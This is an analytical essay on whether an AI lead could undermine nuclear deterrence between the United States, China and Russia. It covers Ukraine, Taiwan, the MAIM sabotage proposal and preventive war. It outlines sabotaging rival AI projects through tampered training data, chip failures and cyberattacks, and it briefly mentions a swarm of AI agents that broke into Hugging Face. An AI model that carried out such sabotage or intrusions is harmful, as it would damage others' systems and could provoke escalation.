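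- The Soviet Union got China to resume border talks in 1969, but China conceded nothing in the talks.

With only ten cases, judging one differently would change the success rate by ten percentage points. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, still distinguish between crises in which both governments know what the other can do and those in which a threat comes as a surprise. In the first kind, the more easily frightened governments have usually already given way, and relative strength does not predict which of the rest will win. Relative strength matters more when the threat is a surprise, as it was for Japan, which did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb.

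An AI lead might surprise an adversary, for instance if China learned during a crisis that American drones could sink its whole fleet in a day. Beijing might well abandon an invasion. But China, unlike Japan in 1945, could retaliate against American cities. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, argue that believers in nuclear superiority confuse deterrence with compellence, and expect weapons meant to prevent catastrophe to win political concessions. The same confusion could arise with AI. Drones that stop an invasion do not by themselves give anyone the power to change how China governs itself.

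### What Ukraine shows

The war in Ukraine is the longest recent test of how far one side can push a nuclear power without fighting it directly. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Vladimir Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never seen in its history. NATO governments then refused to enforce a no-fly zone or send troops to fight. Joe Biden said direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be World War III.

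Western governments sent Ukraine weapons and intelligence rather than troops. With that help, Ukraine kept its government, drove Russian troops away from Kyiv and retook the city of Kherson in November 2022. Russia had declared the Kherson region part of its territory six weeks earlier, but Ukraine attacked it anyway. William Burns, then CIA director, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk in autumn 2022 that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons. In August 2024 Ukraine seized about 1,000 square kilometres of Russia's Kursk region, parts of which it held until the following spring.

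Russia's nuclear arsenal failed to protect land that Russia had just annexed, and even some land that was indisputably Russian. But it probably helped keep NATO out of the war and slow the supply of weapons. The United States sent Ukraine rocket launchers in 2022, but waited until October 2023 to supply the longer-range ATACMS missiles that those launchers can fire, and until November 2024 to let Ukraine fire them into Russia.

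The delays matter for the case for an AI lead because the United States already had these missiles. Limited stocks explain part of the delay, but Washington also feared Russia's reaction. Better technology would not have removed that fear, but it might have let Ukraine do more with weapons its allies were willing to send, such as short-range drones.

The effect of Putin's warnings is hard to separate from the effect of the arsenal itself, because Biden would have had good reason to avoid a war with Russia even if Putin had never mentioned nuclear weapons. Deterrence also restrained Russia. In the first three years of the war, Russia did not bomb the depots in Poland through which most Western weapons passed, although doing so would have greatly helped its army.

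### The raid on Russia's bombers

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 came closer to Russia's nuclear deterrent than any other operation of the war. Ukrainian agents brought 117 small drones into Russia, hidden in wooden cabins on trucks, and launched them close to the bases, one of which was more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine's security service said drones that lost their radio link used AI to continue along a planned route.

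Moscow could have invoked the clause in its 2024 doctrine about attacks that disrupt its nuclear response, but it retaliated with large conventional attacks on Ukrainian cities. The loss of seven Tu-95s and a few other aircraft did not endanger its ability to launch a retaliatory nuclear strike, because its submarines and land-based missiles were untouched. A nuclear strike on Ukraine might also have led China, Russia's most important partner, to withdraw its support.

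The raid shows that a government may tolerate losing a few nuclear bombers, but it is poor evidence of how a government would react if it thought it was about to lose its whole deterrent. It also mattered who attacked. Russia was trying to conquer Ukraine, so Ukraine had more at stake than Russia and very little reason to hold back. If American drones had struck the same bases, Russia's leaders might have taken the attack for the start of a disarming strike by a country able to carry one out.

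### Could AI protect Taiwan?

Taiwan is where an AI lead could do most without threatening the Chinese state. An invasion fleet would have to cross a strait about 130 km wide at its narrowest point, and drones could attack it there. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape". AI could help the drones recognise landing ships, choose different targets and continue after jamming cuts their radio links.

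Ukraine offers some evidence that this can work. It has hardly any navy, but by 2024 its missiles and sea drones had driven most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet from its main base in Crimea. The same approach might not work for Taiwan, because China has a far larger fleet and could bomb Taiwan's drones before they were launched.

Drones over the strait would also give the United States fewer reasons to attack the Chinese mainland. An American commander who wanted to protect aircraft carriers might otherwise bomb China's DF-26 launchers, only some of which have a nuclear role. China could mistake this for an attack on its nuclear forces. Downes and Glaser point out that conventional fighting can also destroy early-warning and command systems and give one or both sides a reason to use nuclear weapons. Sinking landing ships at sea carries less risk of nuclear escalation.

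An AI lead does not remove the danger of nuclear war, because defeat itself might frighten Chinese leaders into using nuclear weapons. *Confronting Armageddon* (2024) describes 15 war games about Taiwan run by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Chinese teams were under the most pressure to use nuclear weapons when their invasion was failing so badly that it might endanger Communist Party rule. The researchers concluded that the United States would need to offer China a way out as well as defeat its forces. Players in a war game may not act as Chinese leaders would, but the finding matches the Pentagon's view that such a defeat could lead Beijing to consider using nuclear weapons first.

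China could also blockade Taiwan. Drones that sink landing ships would not bring in the fuel and food that Taiwan has to import. The United States would then have to decide whether to take the next dangerous step by sending ships through the blockade. An AI lead gives the defender a clearer advantage against an invasion than against a blockade.

### Would anyone use nuclear weapons against a drone swarm?

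In footnote 34 of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that even if nuclear weapons still work, an attacker might decide that a democracy was bluffing about using them. He is unsure whether a democracy would use them against a drone swarm, even one with a substantial chance of conquering it. He suggests that drone swarms might be "less severe than nuclear attacks but more severe than conventional attacks".

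Suppose Chinese drones disabled Britain's airfields, surrounded its ministries and killed only a few hundred people. The prime minister could order the submarine on patrol to fire its nuclear missiles, but China would probably destroy London in return. The prime minister might prefer occupation. If Beijing expected that choice, Britain's missiles would not protect it.

However, NATO faced much the same problem for most of the Cold War. It expected Soviet tanks to overrun West Germany and threatened to use nuclear weapons first if they did. Many people doubted the threat, but the Soviet Union never tested it. France still keeps the option of a single nuclear strike as a final warning to an attacker that has threatened its vital interests. Drones might be faster than tanks and kill fewer people, but conquest would be just as serious for the conquered country.

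An attacker could also take a country in small steps, each meant to be too small to provoke a nuclear war, but it wouldn't know in advance which step would provoke one. If each of ten steps had a 5 percent chance of causing nuclear retaliation, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10). Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Ukraine entered Kursk in 2024, although Britain and Russia had nuclear weapons, but neither tried to conquer its opponent. No state has yet tried to conquer a country that could retaliate against it with nuclear weapons.

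Amodei's argument also applies to democracies tempted to call a rival's bluff. Suppose a coalition used drones to seize China's artificial islands in the South China Sea, killing very few people. China's leaders would find it hard to justify nuclear war over the islands, so the coalition might succeed. If the drones then tried to arrest those leaders in Beijing, the threat of nuclear retaliation would be much more believable, because the people deciding whether to launch would be about to lose power and perhaps their lives. The coalition's leaders would be risking their own cities for a change of government abroad.

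In each case the country defending its own territory or government has more at stake than the attacker. A democracy that threatened the Communist Party's survival, expecting Beijing not to use nuclear weapons, would be relying on Chinese leaders to be less determined than Amodei hopes democratic leaders would be. He also warns that disagreement about whether nuclear deterrence works could be destabilising. A coalition that thinks a swarm is too mild to justify a nuclear response might attack a government that disagrees.

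### What happens to the higher aims

The same reasoning can be applied to the six aims of a democratic lead.

| Aim | If China and Russia keep a second strike | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defend against AI-enabled attack | Within reach | Companies and governments have to use the better defences |
| Deter an invasion | Within reach, especially across water | A losing government might use nuclear weapons |
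| Contain the autocracy | Partly within reach, through trade and technology | Other countries may still buy from China |
| Limit repression inside it | Mostly out of reach | The government may see this as a threat to its survival |
| Make it accept terms | Possible for limited terms that leave it a way out | The balance of stakes often favours the government under pressure |
| Dominate it militarily | Local victories are possible; defeating the state is not | Retaliation |

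Containment is less dangerous than an attack, but it may not change what a government does. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic output of North Korea, but have little power to make it do anything it strongly opposes. He calls the record of using sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns to coerce nuclear states "extremely mixed", and thinks even that is generous. An AI lead might add to economic power, but economic power has already failed to make these governments give way.

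Repression is even harder to change from outside. The United States could not impose its political preferences on Vietnam or on the Taliban in Afghanistan, although neither had nuclear weapons. China has them, and its leaders care more about controlling their own country than foreign governments care about changing how they rule it. A democratic lead in AI might help Chinese citizens communicate safely or leave the country, but it could not force the government to dismantle its surveillance system.

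A nuclear-armed rival may agree to terms if the demand is limited. Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba but did not insist on the removal of Fidel Castro, so Khrushchev could accept and still claim that he had protected the island. The United States might similarly ask China to let inspectors verify limits on its most dangerous AI systems, in return for the same limits on American ones. An AI lead could make Beijing more interested in such a deal. It would not help much if the United States demanded that China accept permanent inferiority, since Chinese leaders might see this as a matter of survival.

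Military domination, in the sense of being able to win any war, is out of reach. American forces with much better AI might sink China's surface fleet or defeat Russian troops in the Baltic states, but they could not then march on Beijing or Moscow. The more completely they won, the more the losing government might fear an invasion.

### What is at stake in the race?

If nuclear deterrence protects China from a democratic lead in AI, it also protects the United States from a Chinese lead. If China led by two years but could not find American submarines, it might steal more secrets, win more export markets and prevail in a naval battle near its own coast. But it could not conquer the United States without risking the destruction of its own cities. Falling behind would harm the United States, but it would not lead to a global totalitarian dictatorship, the outcome Amodei fears most.

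Whether deterrence holds affects how much danger is worth accepting to stay ahead in AI. A government might reasonably deploy an AI system that its engineers did not fully trust if coming second meant conquest, but it would have less reason to take that risk if coming second meant lost markets and a weaker navy. Lalwani advises governments to be careful about saying they must race to be first, because such statements could encourage dangerous nuclear competition.

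If AI cannot defeat a second strike, both the United States and the Chinese government would survive falling behind. If it can, a lead could be decisive, but Beijing would also have far more reason to prevent an American one. An essay that treats a Chinese lead as conquest and an American lead as a safe way to bargain needs to explain why deterrence would work in only one direction. The United States has a larger arsenal and quieter submarines, but these strengthen American deterrence, which is a reason to worry less about falling behind.

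Amodei could answer that the stakes would be lower but still high. Deterrence would not stop AI-enabled repression inside China or a takeover by propaganda, and a small lag might still grow until the leading side could find its rival's nuclear-armed submarines. These are reasons to keep up, but they support a steady effort over many years better than they support taking large risks to win quickly.

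### Countries without nuclear weapons

The strongest reply is that most democracies have no nuclear weapons. Ukraine had many Soviet warheads on its territory after 1991, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine gave them up under an agreement in which the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and no formal defence treaty with the United States. A Chinese AI lead could be disastrous for Taiwan even if China still could not find America's nuclear-armed submarines.

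Japan, South Korea and most of NATO rely on an American promise to defend them, if necessary with nuclear weapons. The promise has always been open to doubt, because keeping it would mean risking American cities to protect someone else's. Charles de Gaulle asked Kennedy in 1961 whether he would trade New York for Paris. Denis Healey, a British defence minister in the 1960s, thought a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that Europeans needed a 95 percent chance to feel safe.

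A drone swarm would make the American promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons harder to believe. If Amodei is unsure that a democracy would use nuclear weapons to save itself from a swarm, he has more reason to doubt that the United States would use them to save Estonia. An ally that lost confidence in the promise might build its own bomb. In a survey that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs published in 2022, 71 percent of South Koreans wanted their country to have nuclear weapons.

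Even if nuclear deterrence holds, there is still a case for staying ahead in AI to help these countries defend themselves, which does not require the power to defeat China or Russia. They would benefit only if the lead were shared with them. A better model in an American data centre would not protect Taiwan unless it improved the drones, air defences and networks that Taiwan already had when the fighting began. A Chinese blockade could keep new drones from reaching the island, and cutting the undersea cables could make it hard to use the model.

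## If nuclear deterrence is failing, what would each side do?

Suppose American AI is about to make China's second strike unreliable, or that Chinese leaders believe it is. Their missiles still work today, but within a few years American forces might be able to destroy or intercept nearly all of them. Beijing could use its nuclear weapons while it still had them, prepare to launch on warning, attack the American AI programme, or accept whatever terms Washington offered. Russia would face the same choice, with many more warheads than China but little hope of catching up in AI.

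### Acting now or waiting

The rule that justified keeping up in AI also applies to a rival that fears for its deterrent. With p as the rival's own estimate of the chance of losing it, L as the loss and C as the cost of acting now, acting is worthwhile if

p × L > C

In an illustrative case, a rival would lose 100 if the harm occurred and 20 by acting to prevent it. It should act if it puts the probability of harm at 0.3, because its expected loss from waiting is 30, but wait if it puts the probability at 0.1, because that loss is only 10. This assumes that acting always removes the danger. If acting worked only half the time, the expected benefit in the first case would fall from 30 to 15, and the rival would wait there too.

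How much a government would lose by acting depends heavily on what it does. A nuclear attack on the United States would bring retaliation, so China would lose about as much as it was trying to save, and under the rule it should almost never attack. Secretly sabotaging a data centre might mean a loss of only 5, in which case even the rival with a probability of 0.1 should try it. A frightened government would therefore probably turn to sabotage long before it considered a nuclear strike.

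In a crisis, leaders' reasons for not launching can weaken within hours. If Chinese leaders thought American missiles were about to arrive, they would expect to suffer a nuclear attack whatever they did, so they would seem to have much less to lose by launching first. In the most dangerous version of this problem, which Schelling called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", each side may strike because it thinks the other is about to, even if both would rather not fight.

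| Response | When it becomes attractive | Main danger to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Use nuclear weapons first | In a crisis, if an attack seems imminent | Almost certain retaliation |
| Launch on warning or automatic launch | When missiles or leaders seem vulnerable | A false alarm or an unauthorised launch |
| Sabotage or bomb the AI programme | Before the lead becomes decisive | Retaliation, possibly for only a short delay |
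| Settle | When the terms leave the government in power | The leader may demand more later |

The quickest way to make a weakened force more threatening would be to prepare to launch it automatically. Goldstein and Salib describe a system that would fire unless its operators cancelled the launch at regular intervals. Killing the leadership would then cause a launch, but a broken cable might also cause one. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point.

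Settling is the safest response if the deal lasts, but the political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why it might not. Because war harms both sides, two governments should usually be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. But a state that is growing stronger cannot easily convince its rival that it won't demand more later, so the rival may choose to fight while it still has a chance. Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain has this weakness, since China would have to trust a country able to destroy its missiles.

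The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a bleaker argument that mutual assured destruction no longer deters a government that regards the loss of its sovereignty as worse than nuclear war. In the terms of the rule, L is then larger than the cost of war. Some leaders may think this way at the last moment, but a nuclear war would also destroy the government they were trying to save, so most would look hard for another way out.

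### When the two sides disagree about the deterrent

The probability in the rule is the rival's estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose the true chance that AI will defeat China's deterrent is 5 percent, but Beijing thinks it is 30 percent. Beijing acts on its estimate and starts a conflict over a danger that probably never existed. Amodei warns at the end of footnote 34 that "differing assessments of the effectiveness of the nuclear deterrent" could be destabilising.

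| | Rival thinks its deterrent works | Rival thinks its deterrent is failing |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader thinks it works** | Neither side has a new reason to act | Rival may attack although the leader plans nothing |
| **Leader thinks it is failing** | Leader pushes too far and the rival refuses to give way | Rival seeks a deal or acts before it is too late |

The two cases where the governments disagree are dangerous because each acts sensibly given what it believes. For example, an American president might threaten China's leaders, confident that none of their submarines could escape, while those leaders knew that one could.

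The Soviet Union lived with such fears in the early 1980s. In 1981 the KGB began Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. According to a declassified American intelligence review from 1990, the KGB also had a computer model that estimated Soviet power relative to an American score of 100. Its analysts considered a Soviet score of about 60 safe, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. Historians disagree about how frightened the leadership really was. Moscow did not strike, so a belief that one's position is getting worse isn't enough on its own to start a war. But the United States had no plan for a surprise attack at the time, and a slightly more frightened Soviet government might have misread American exercises.

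Errors could be more common with AI because nobody may be able to tell when a rival has crossed the threshold. In 1949, paper filters on American weather aircraft caught radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test. The Modern War Institute notes that some senior American officials still didn't want to believe the test had happened. An AI system able to redesign missile defences would leave no such trace. A government would have to infer its existence from espionage, chip purchases and company announcements, and companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate.

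China may currently worry less than American writers assume. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will follow American AI development closely through espionage. But it also reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. If the Chinese sceptics are wrong, Beijing might react late and in a hurry.

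American officials could raise China's estimate with their own statements. A speech promising an AI "wonder weapon" would be evidence for Chinese planners, whether or not the weapon was possible. The Modern War Institute advises officials to moderate such claims for this reason. Essays by the heads of AI companies can have a similar effect, because foreign governments may not draw a sharp line between a company and the state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military writers treated the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power.

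### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed that states deter one another in AI by threatening sabotage, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then at Scale AI. Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. The expectation of this response should deter states from trying.

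They argue that the United States and China are already in this position because large AI projects are easy to find and easy to damage. A rival could move up through five steps:

1. Spy on the project, for example by breaking into its developers' phones and workplace messages.
2. Sabotage it secretly, by tampering with training data or making the chips fail more often.
3. Attack its data centres, cooling systems or power plants openly with cyberattacks.
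4. Bomb the data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. Threaten other things the state values, or widen the conflict.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that bombing would rarely be necessary because secret sabotage could often be enough. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so developers might blame a disappointing model on bad luck. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as an example of this kind of sabotage.

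The proposal also includes ways to stop sabotage from growing into a war. Governments would tell one another what they would do at each step, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that runs only ordinary commercial AI. AI inspectors might one day check a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules. The most controversial measure is an agreement between states not to protect their data centres against attack. It copies the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which Washington and Moscow agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles.

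Under MAIM, as under mutual assured destruction, both rivals can be hurt, but the damage is far smaller. A nuclear second strike can destroy a country, whereas a ruined data centre can be rebuilt with money and time. The researchers survive, and so do any copies of the model stored elsewhere. Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might accept the risk of losing several data centres and build more.

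Secrecy also makes sabotage a weaker deterrent. Sabotage deters only if the target knows that the rival can and will do it, yet the most useful sabotage depends on the target not noticing. If China quietly corrupted an American training run, the developers might not suspect sabotage and might conclude instead that they needed more chips.

Deciding when to act would be hard too. Satellites can detect a nuclear launch, but MAIM requires a state to act against a danger that does not yet exist. China might tolerate a model that was good at programming and attack one that could automate research, but the same model may do both. Open attacks could also lead to a larger war. Washington would treat a missile strike on a data centre in Texas as an attack on the United States, and the more important it thought AI was, the harder it would retaliate. Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab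 Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, so the strikes are weak evidence of what would follow an attack on a nuclear power.

The threat of sabotage is also less mutual for Russia than for China, because Russia has few AI projects and would lose almost nothing if others sabotaged them in return. It could instead fear conventional retaliation, sanctions, or the loss of China's support.

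*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive attack and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry so hard to disrupt that an attack would achieve little, whereas the MAIM proposal would leave data centres exposed.

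The disagreement depends on what causes attacks. If rivals attack because they see an easy opportunity, stronger data centres prevent war by raising C and lowering the chance of success. But if they attack because they fear domination, stronger data centres may frighten them into acting before construction is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize the second danger. They estimate that building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, which would give a rival several years to act. Protection that several countries could build at the same time would be less alarming than protection for one country far in the lead.

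### How likely is a preventive war?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios in which a state might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They concluded that the absolute probability of war was low, and that a state would be more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's monopoly. RAND published a version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

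The study's "low" rating is a judgement based on political reasoning, with no measured frequency behind it. It depends on the expected shift in power, how well force would work, the costs of using it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, quotes the study in his newsletter *Import AI 430* as finding the danger greatest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind has time to catch up and much less reason to attack.

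A country may be more likely to attack to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one, because it would be the stronger side. It would already know that AGI was possible, would have better weapons, and might face a rival whose programme was still small. A country trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack a stronger opponent on the basis of a forecast. The danger may therefore come from the leader, even if the leader is a democracy. Stokes, an American analyst, has written that Washington should consider strikes on the data centres of a Chinese AGI project if China seemed close to building AGI first.

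History suggests that such wars are rare between nuclear powers. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The United States seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China's first test in 1964, but held back. The Soviet Union also did not carry out its 1969 threats against China. These cases are somewhat reassuring, but none involved a rival that seemed about to become permanently dominant.

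Being first to advanced AI may also bring a smaller advantage than leaders fear. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that armies adapt to each other under fire, which limits what even a perfect intelligence could achieve, so states gain less than they expect by being first. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* puts the chance that sole possession of superintelligence would give a decisive strategic advantage at under 10 percent. If such an advantage would do a rival 100 units of harm and acting to prevent it would do 20, a rival that shared this estimate would expect less than 10 units of harm from waiting, and so would wait.

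*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants had to respond to news that someone had developed AGI. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Participants in an exercise do not bear the consequences of their choices, but the result still suggests that officials who believe AI would be decisive could act hastily before anyone has shown that the belief is correct.

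### What the United States did with its monopoly

The closest precedent for a democracy that can attack without facing nuclear retaliation is the period from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, went to a foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make Moscow easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket and conceded very little.

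The nuclear monopoly gave Washington little control over events. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled atomic energy and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and by the summer of 1949 Mao Zedong's armies held most of China's large cities.

The bomb may have contributed to some American successes. Soviet troops left northern Iran in May 1946, and Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman moved B-29 bombers to Britain, though they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Stalin did not shoot down the planes that supplied the city, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949. The American nuclear monopoly may also have discouraged a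 Soviet attack on western Europe, although the Soviet Union had just lost more than 20 million people and had other reasons to avoid another war.

Several things kept the United States from using its advantage in a preventive war:

- The arsenal was small. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that it had components for only about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948.
- Military planners doubted that it would be enough. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make Moscow surrender, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in return.
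- Truman disliked the weapon. He told advisers in 1948 that it was for wiping out women, children and unarmed people, and was not an ordinary military weapon.
- Preventive war had little public support. NSC-68, a strategy paper that his advisers wrote in 1950, called the idea generally unacceptable to Americans.

Washington also thought it had more time. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

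This history is only partly encouraging about democratic restraint. Truman held back partly because a war would have been hard to win. A future president with an AI lead might have drones that could hold off the Chinese army and interceptors that could protect American cities, which would remove the most practical obstacles to war and leave the moral ones. The American nuclear monopoly is better evidence about compellence than about restraint. Stalin refused most American demands even before he had a bomb, because he correctly judged that Truman would not use one over Poland or Czechoslovakia.

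Stalin responded by building a bomb as fast as he could and relying on his army in the meantime. He did not attack the American programme, which was out of his reach. China today could reach American data centres with hackers and missiles, and it already has a nuclear deterrent that it could lose.

### Could a disarming threat be right?

The United Nations Charter forbids both the threat and the use of force, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice said that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. The judges could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its own survival was at stake. A threat to disarm China unless it changed its government would fall well outside that case.

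A nuclear attack on silos would also kill huge numbers of people who had no part in the dispute, because weapons that explode at ground level throw up radioactive dust that drifts for hundreds of kilometres. In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), America's Catholic bishops accepted nuclear deterrence on strict conditions but opposed new weapons that could threaten the other side's ability to retaliate, fearing that these would encourage both sides to shoot first.

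AI might weaken the objection about casualties. If drones and hackers could disable every Chinese missile without a nuclear explosion, the attack itself might kill few people. But the attacker would then have unchecked power over 1.4 billion people who had never agreed to it. Goldstein and Salib point out that the only remaining nuclear power could demand tribute or annex territory.

The opposing view is that a decent government could use such power to enforce peace. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a longtime anti-war campaigner, wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as a proposal for preventive nuclear strikes, though Russell hoped the threat would be enough.

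His argument deserves a serious answer because mutual assured destruction raises moral problems of its own. It threatens hundreds of millions of civilians every day, and it may fail. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100). A country that could end this danger, along with dangerous AI projects and mass repression, might prevent more harm than it caused.

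The argument depends on the country remaining decent for as long as it holds the power. If each American administration had a 5 percent chance of abusing it, the chance that at least one of five would do so would be about 23 percent (1 − 0.95^5). Foreign governments could not remove an abusive administration, and powerful AI might make it harder for American voters to remove one. Trying to gain such a monopoly would also be dangerous, since Russia and China would have strong reason to act before it was complete. Russell's threat would have carried much the same risk, though the Soviet Union could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

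### Promises that a rival could believe

The United States could promise never to try to destroy Chinese or Russian second-strike forces, but the promise would be easy to make, so it would prove little. Patell and Guest examine how a country could make such a promise credible even if AI gave it overwhelming power, and they identify two main obstacles. A country that powerful may hardly care about sanctions or a damaged reputation. The people who make the promise may also be replaced by successors who break it.

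Spending a lot of money on reassurance would not prove that a government was honest. A government that planned to dominate its rivals later would gain even more than an honest one from avoiding a war now, so it would spend just as much. Patell and Guest see more promise in penalties that depend on later behaviour. The United States might, for example, place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word, although it is unclear what assets would be valuable enough.

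They also consider changing the AI systems. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave, so that it would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government. Special hardware might limit what models could learn to do, but it could take several years to develop. Beijing would find it hard to check either measure, because American companies could retrain the model or keep another one secret. A model that was harmless itself could also still help scientists invent a better submarine detector.

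Even so, a rival needs only enough reassurance to make waiting the better choice. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt whether AI can defeat its deterrent, whether the United States will get that capability first, and whether it would use it. Suppose China puts the chances of these at 60 percent, 50 percent and 100 percent. The product is 0.3, so by the earlier rule China acts. If American restraint cut only the last figure, to one in three, the product would be 0.1 and China would wait.

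Limits on hardware would be easier to check than promises about intentions. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites, later reduced to one, and satellites could detect whether anyone was building more. A new treaty could limit interceptors in orbit, which are also visible and would be among the most threatening parts of an American disarming capability. That would require Washington to give up much of Golden Dome, and the Trump administration has shown no interest. Satellites cannot count software that finds submarines, so such a treaty would leave some of the danger.

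### Human control and the talks with China

The principle that nuclear powers have come closest to agreeing on is that people should keep control of nuclear launches. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed it for the United States and China in November 2024, and the Modern War Institute writes that both countries have committed to it more than once. Russia's position is less clear. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, considers the principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed what human control means or how to enforce it. For example, a president who had two minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation would technically be in control. Futurism reports that Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists complained that the Pentagon seems to have no standing guidance on how AI should or shouldn't be used in nuclear command and control.

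The pledge mainly reduces the risk of an accidental war. It does nothing to protect China's submarines, and a government afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike might see an automatic launch system as its best protection. Kimball therefore wants the pledge combined with other steps. Nuclear powers would declare that their weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack, give up plans for prompt retaliation, and install "firebreaks" that stop AI systems from taking actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Their armed forces would report regularly on how they use AI, and independent auditors would check the reports.

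A country that trusted its hidden forces, such as submarines, would find it easiest to give up prompt launch. If AI threatened those forces, China would be under pressure to move toward prompt launch instead. Measures to end prompt launch therefore work best if governments adopt them before anyone is confident of finding the submarines.

Kimball urged Trump and Xi to begin talks on nuclear risk and on AI in nuclear weapons systems at their summit in Washington in September 2026. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). As of early October, the two governments planned to hold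 their next exchange by November.

An incident channel could be useful sooner than a treaty. If a swarm of American AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese military network, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered it. American officials could use the channel to deny it and share evidence. Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe them, which might be easier if the two sides had already used the channel for smaller incidents.
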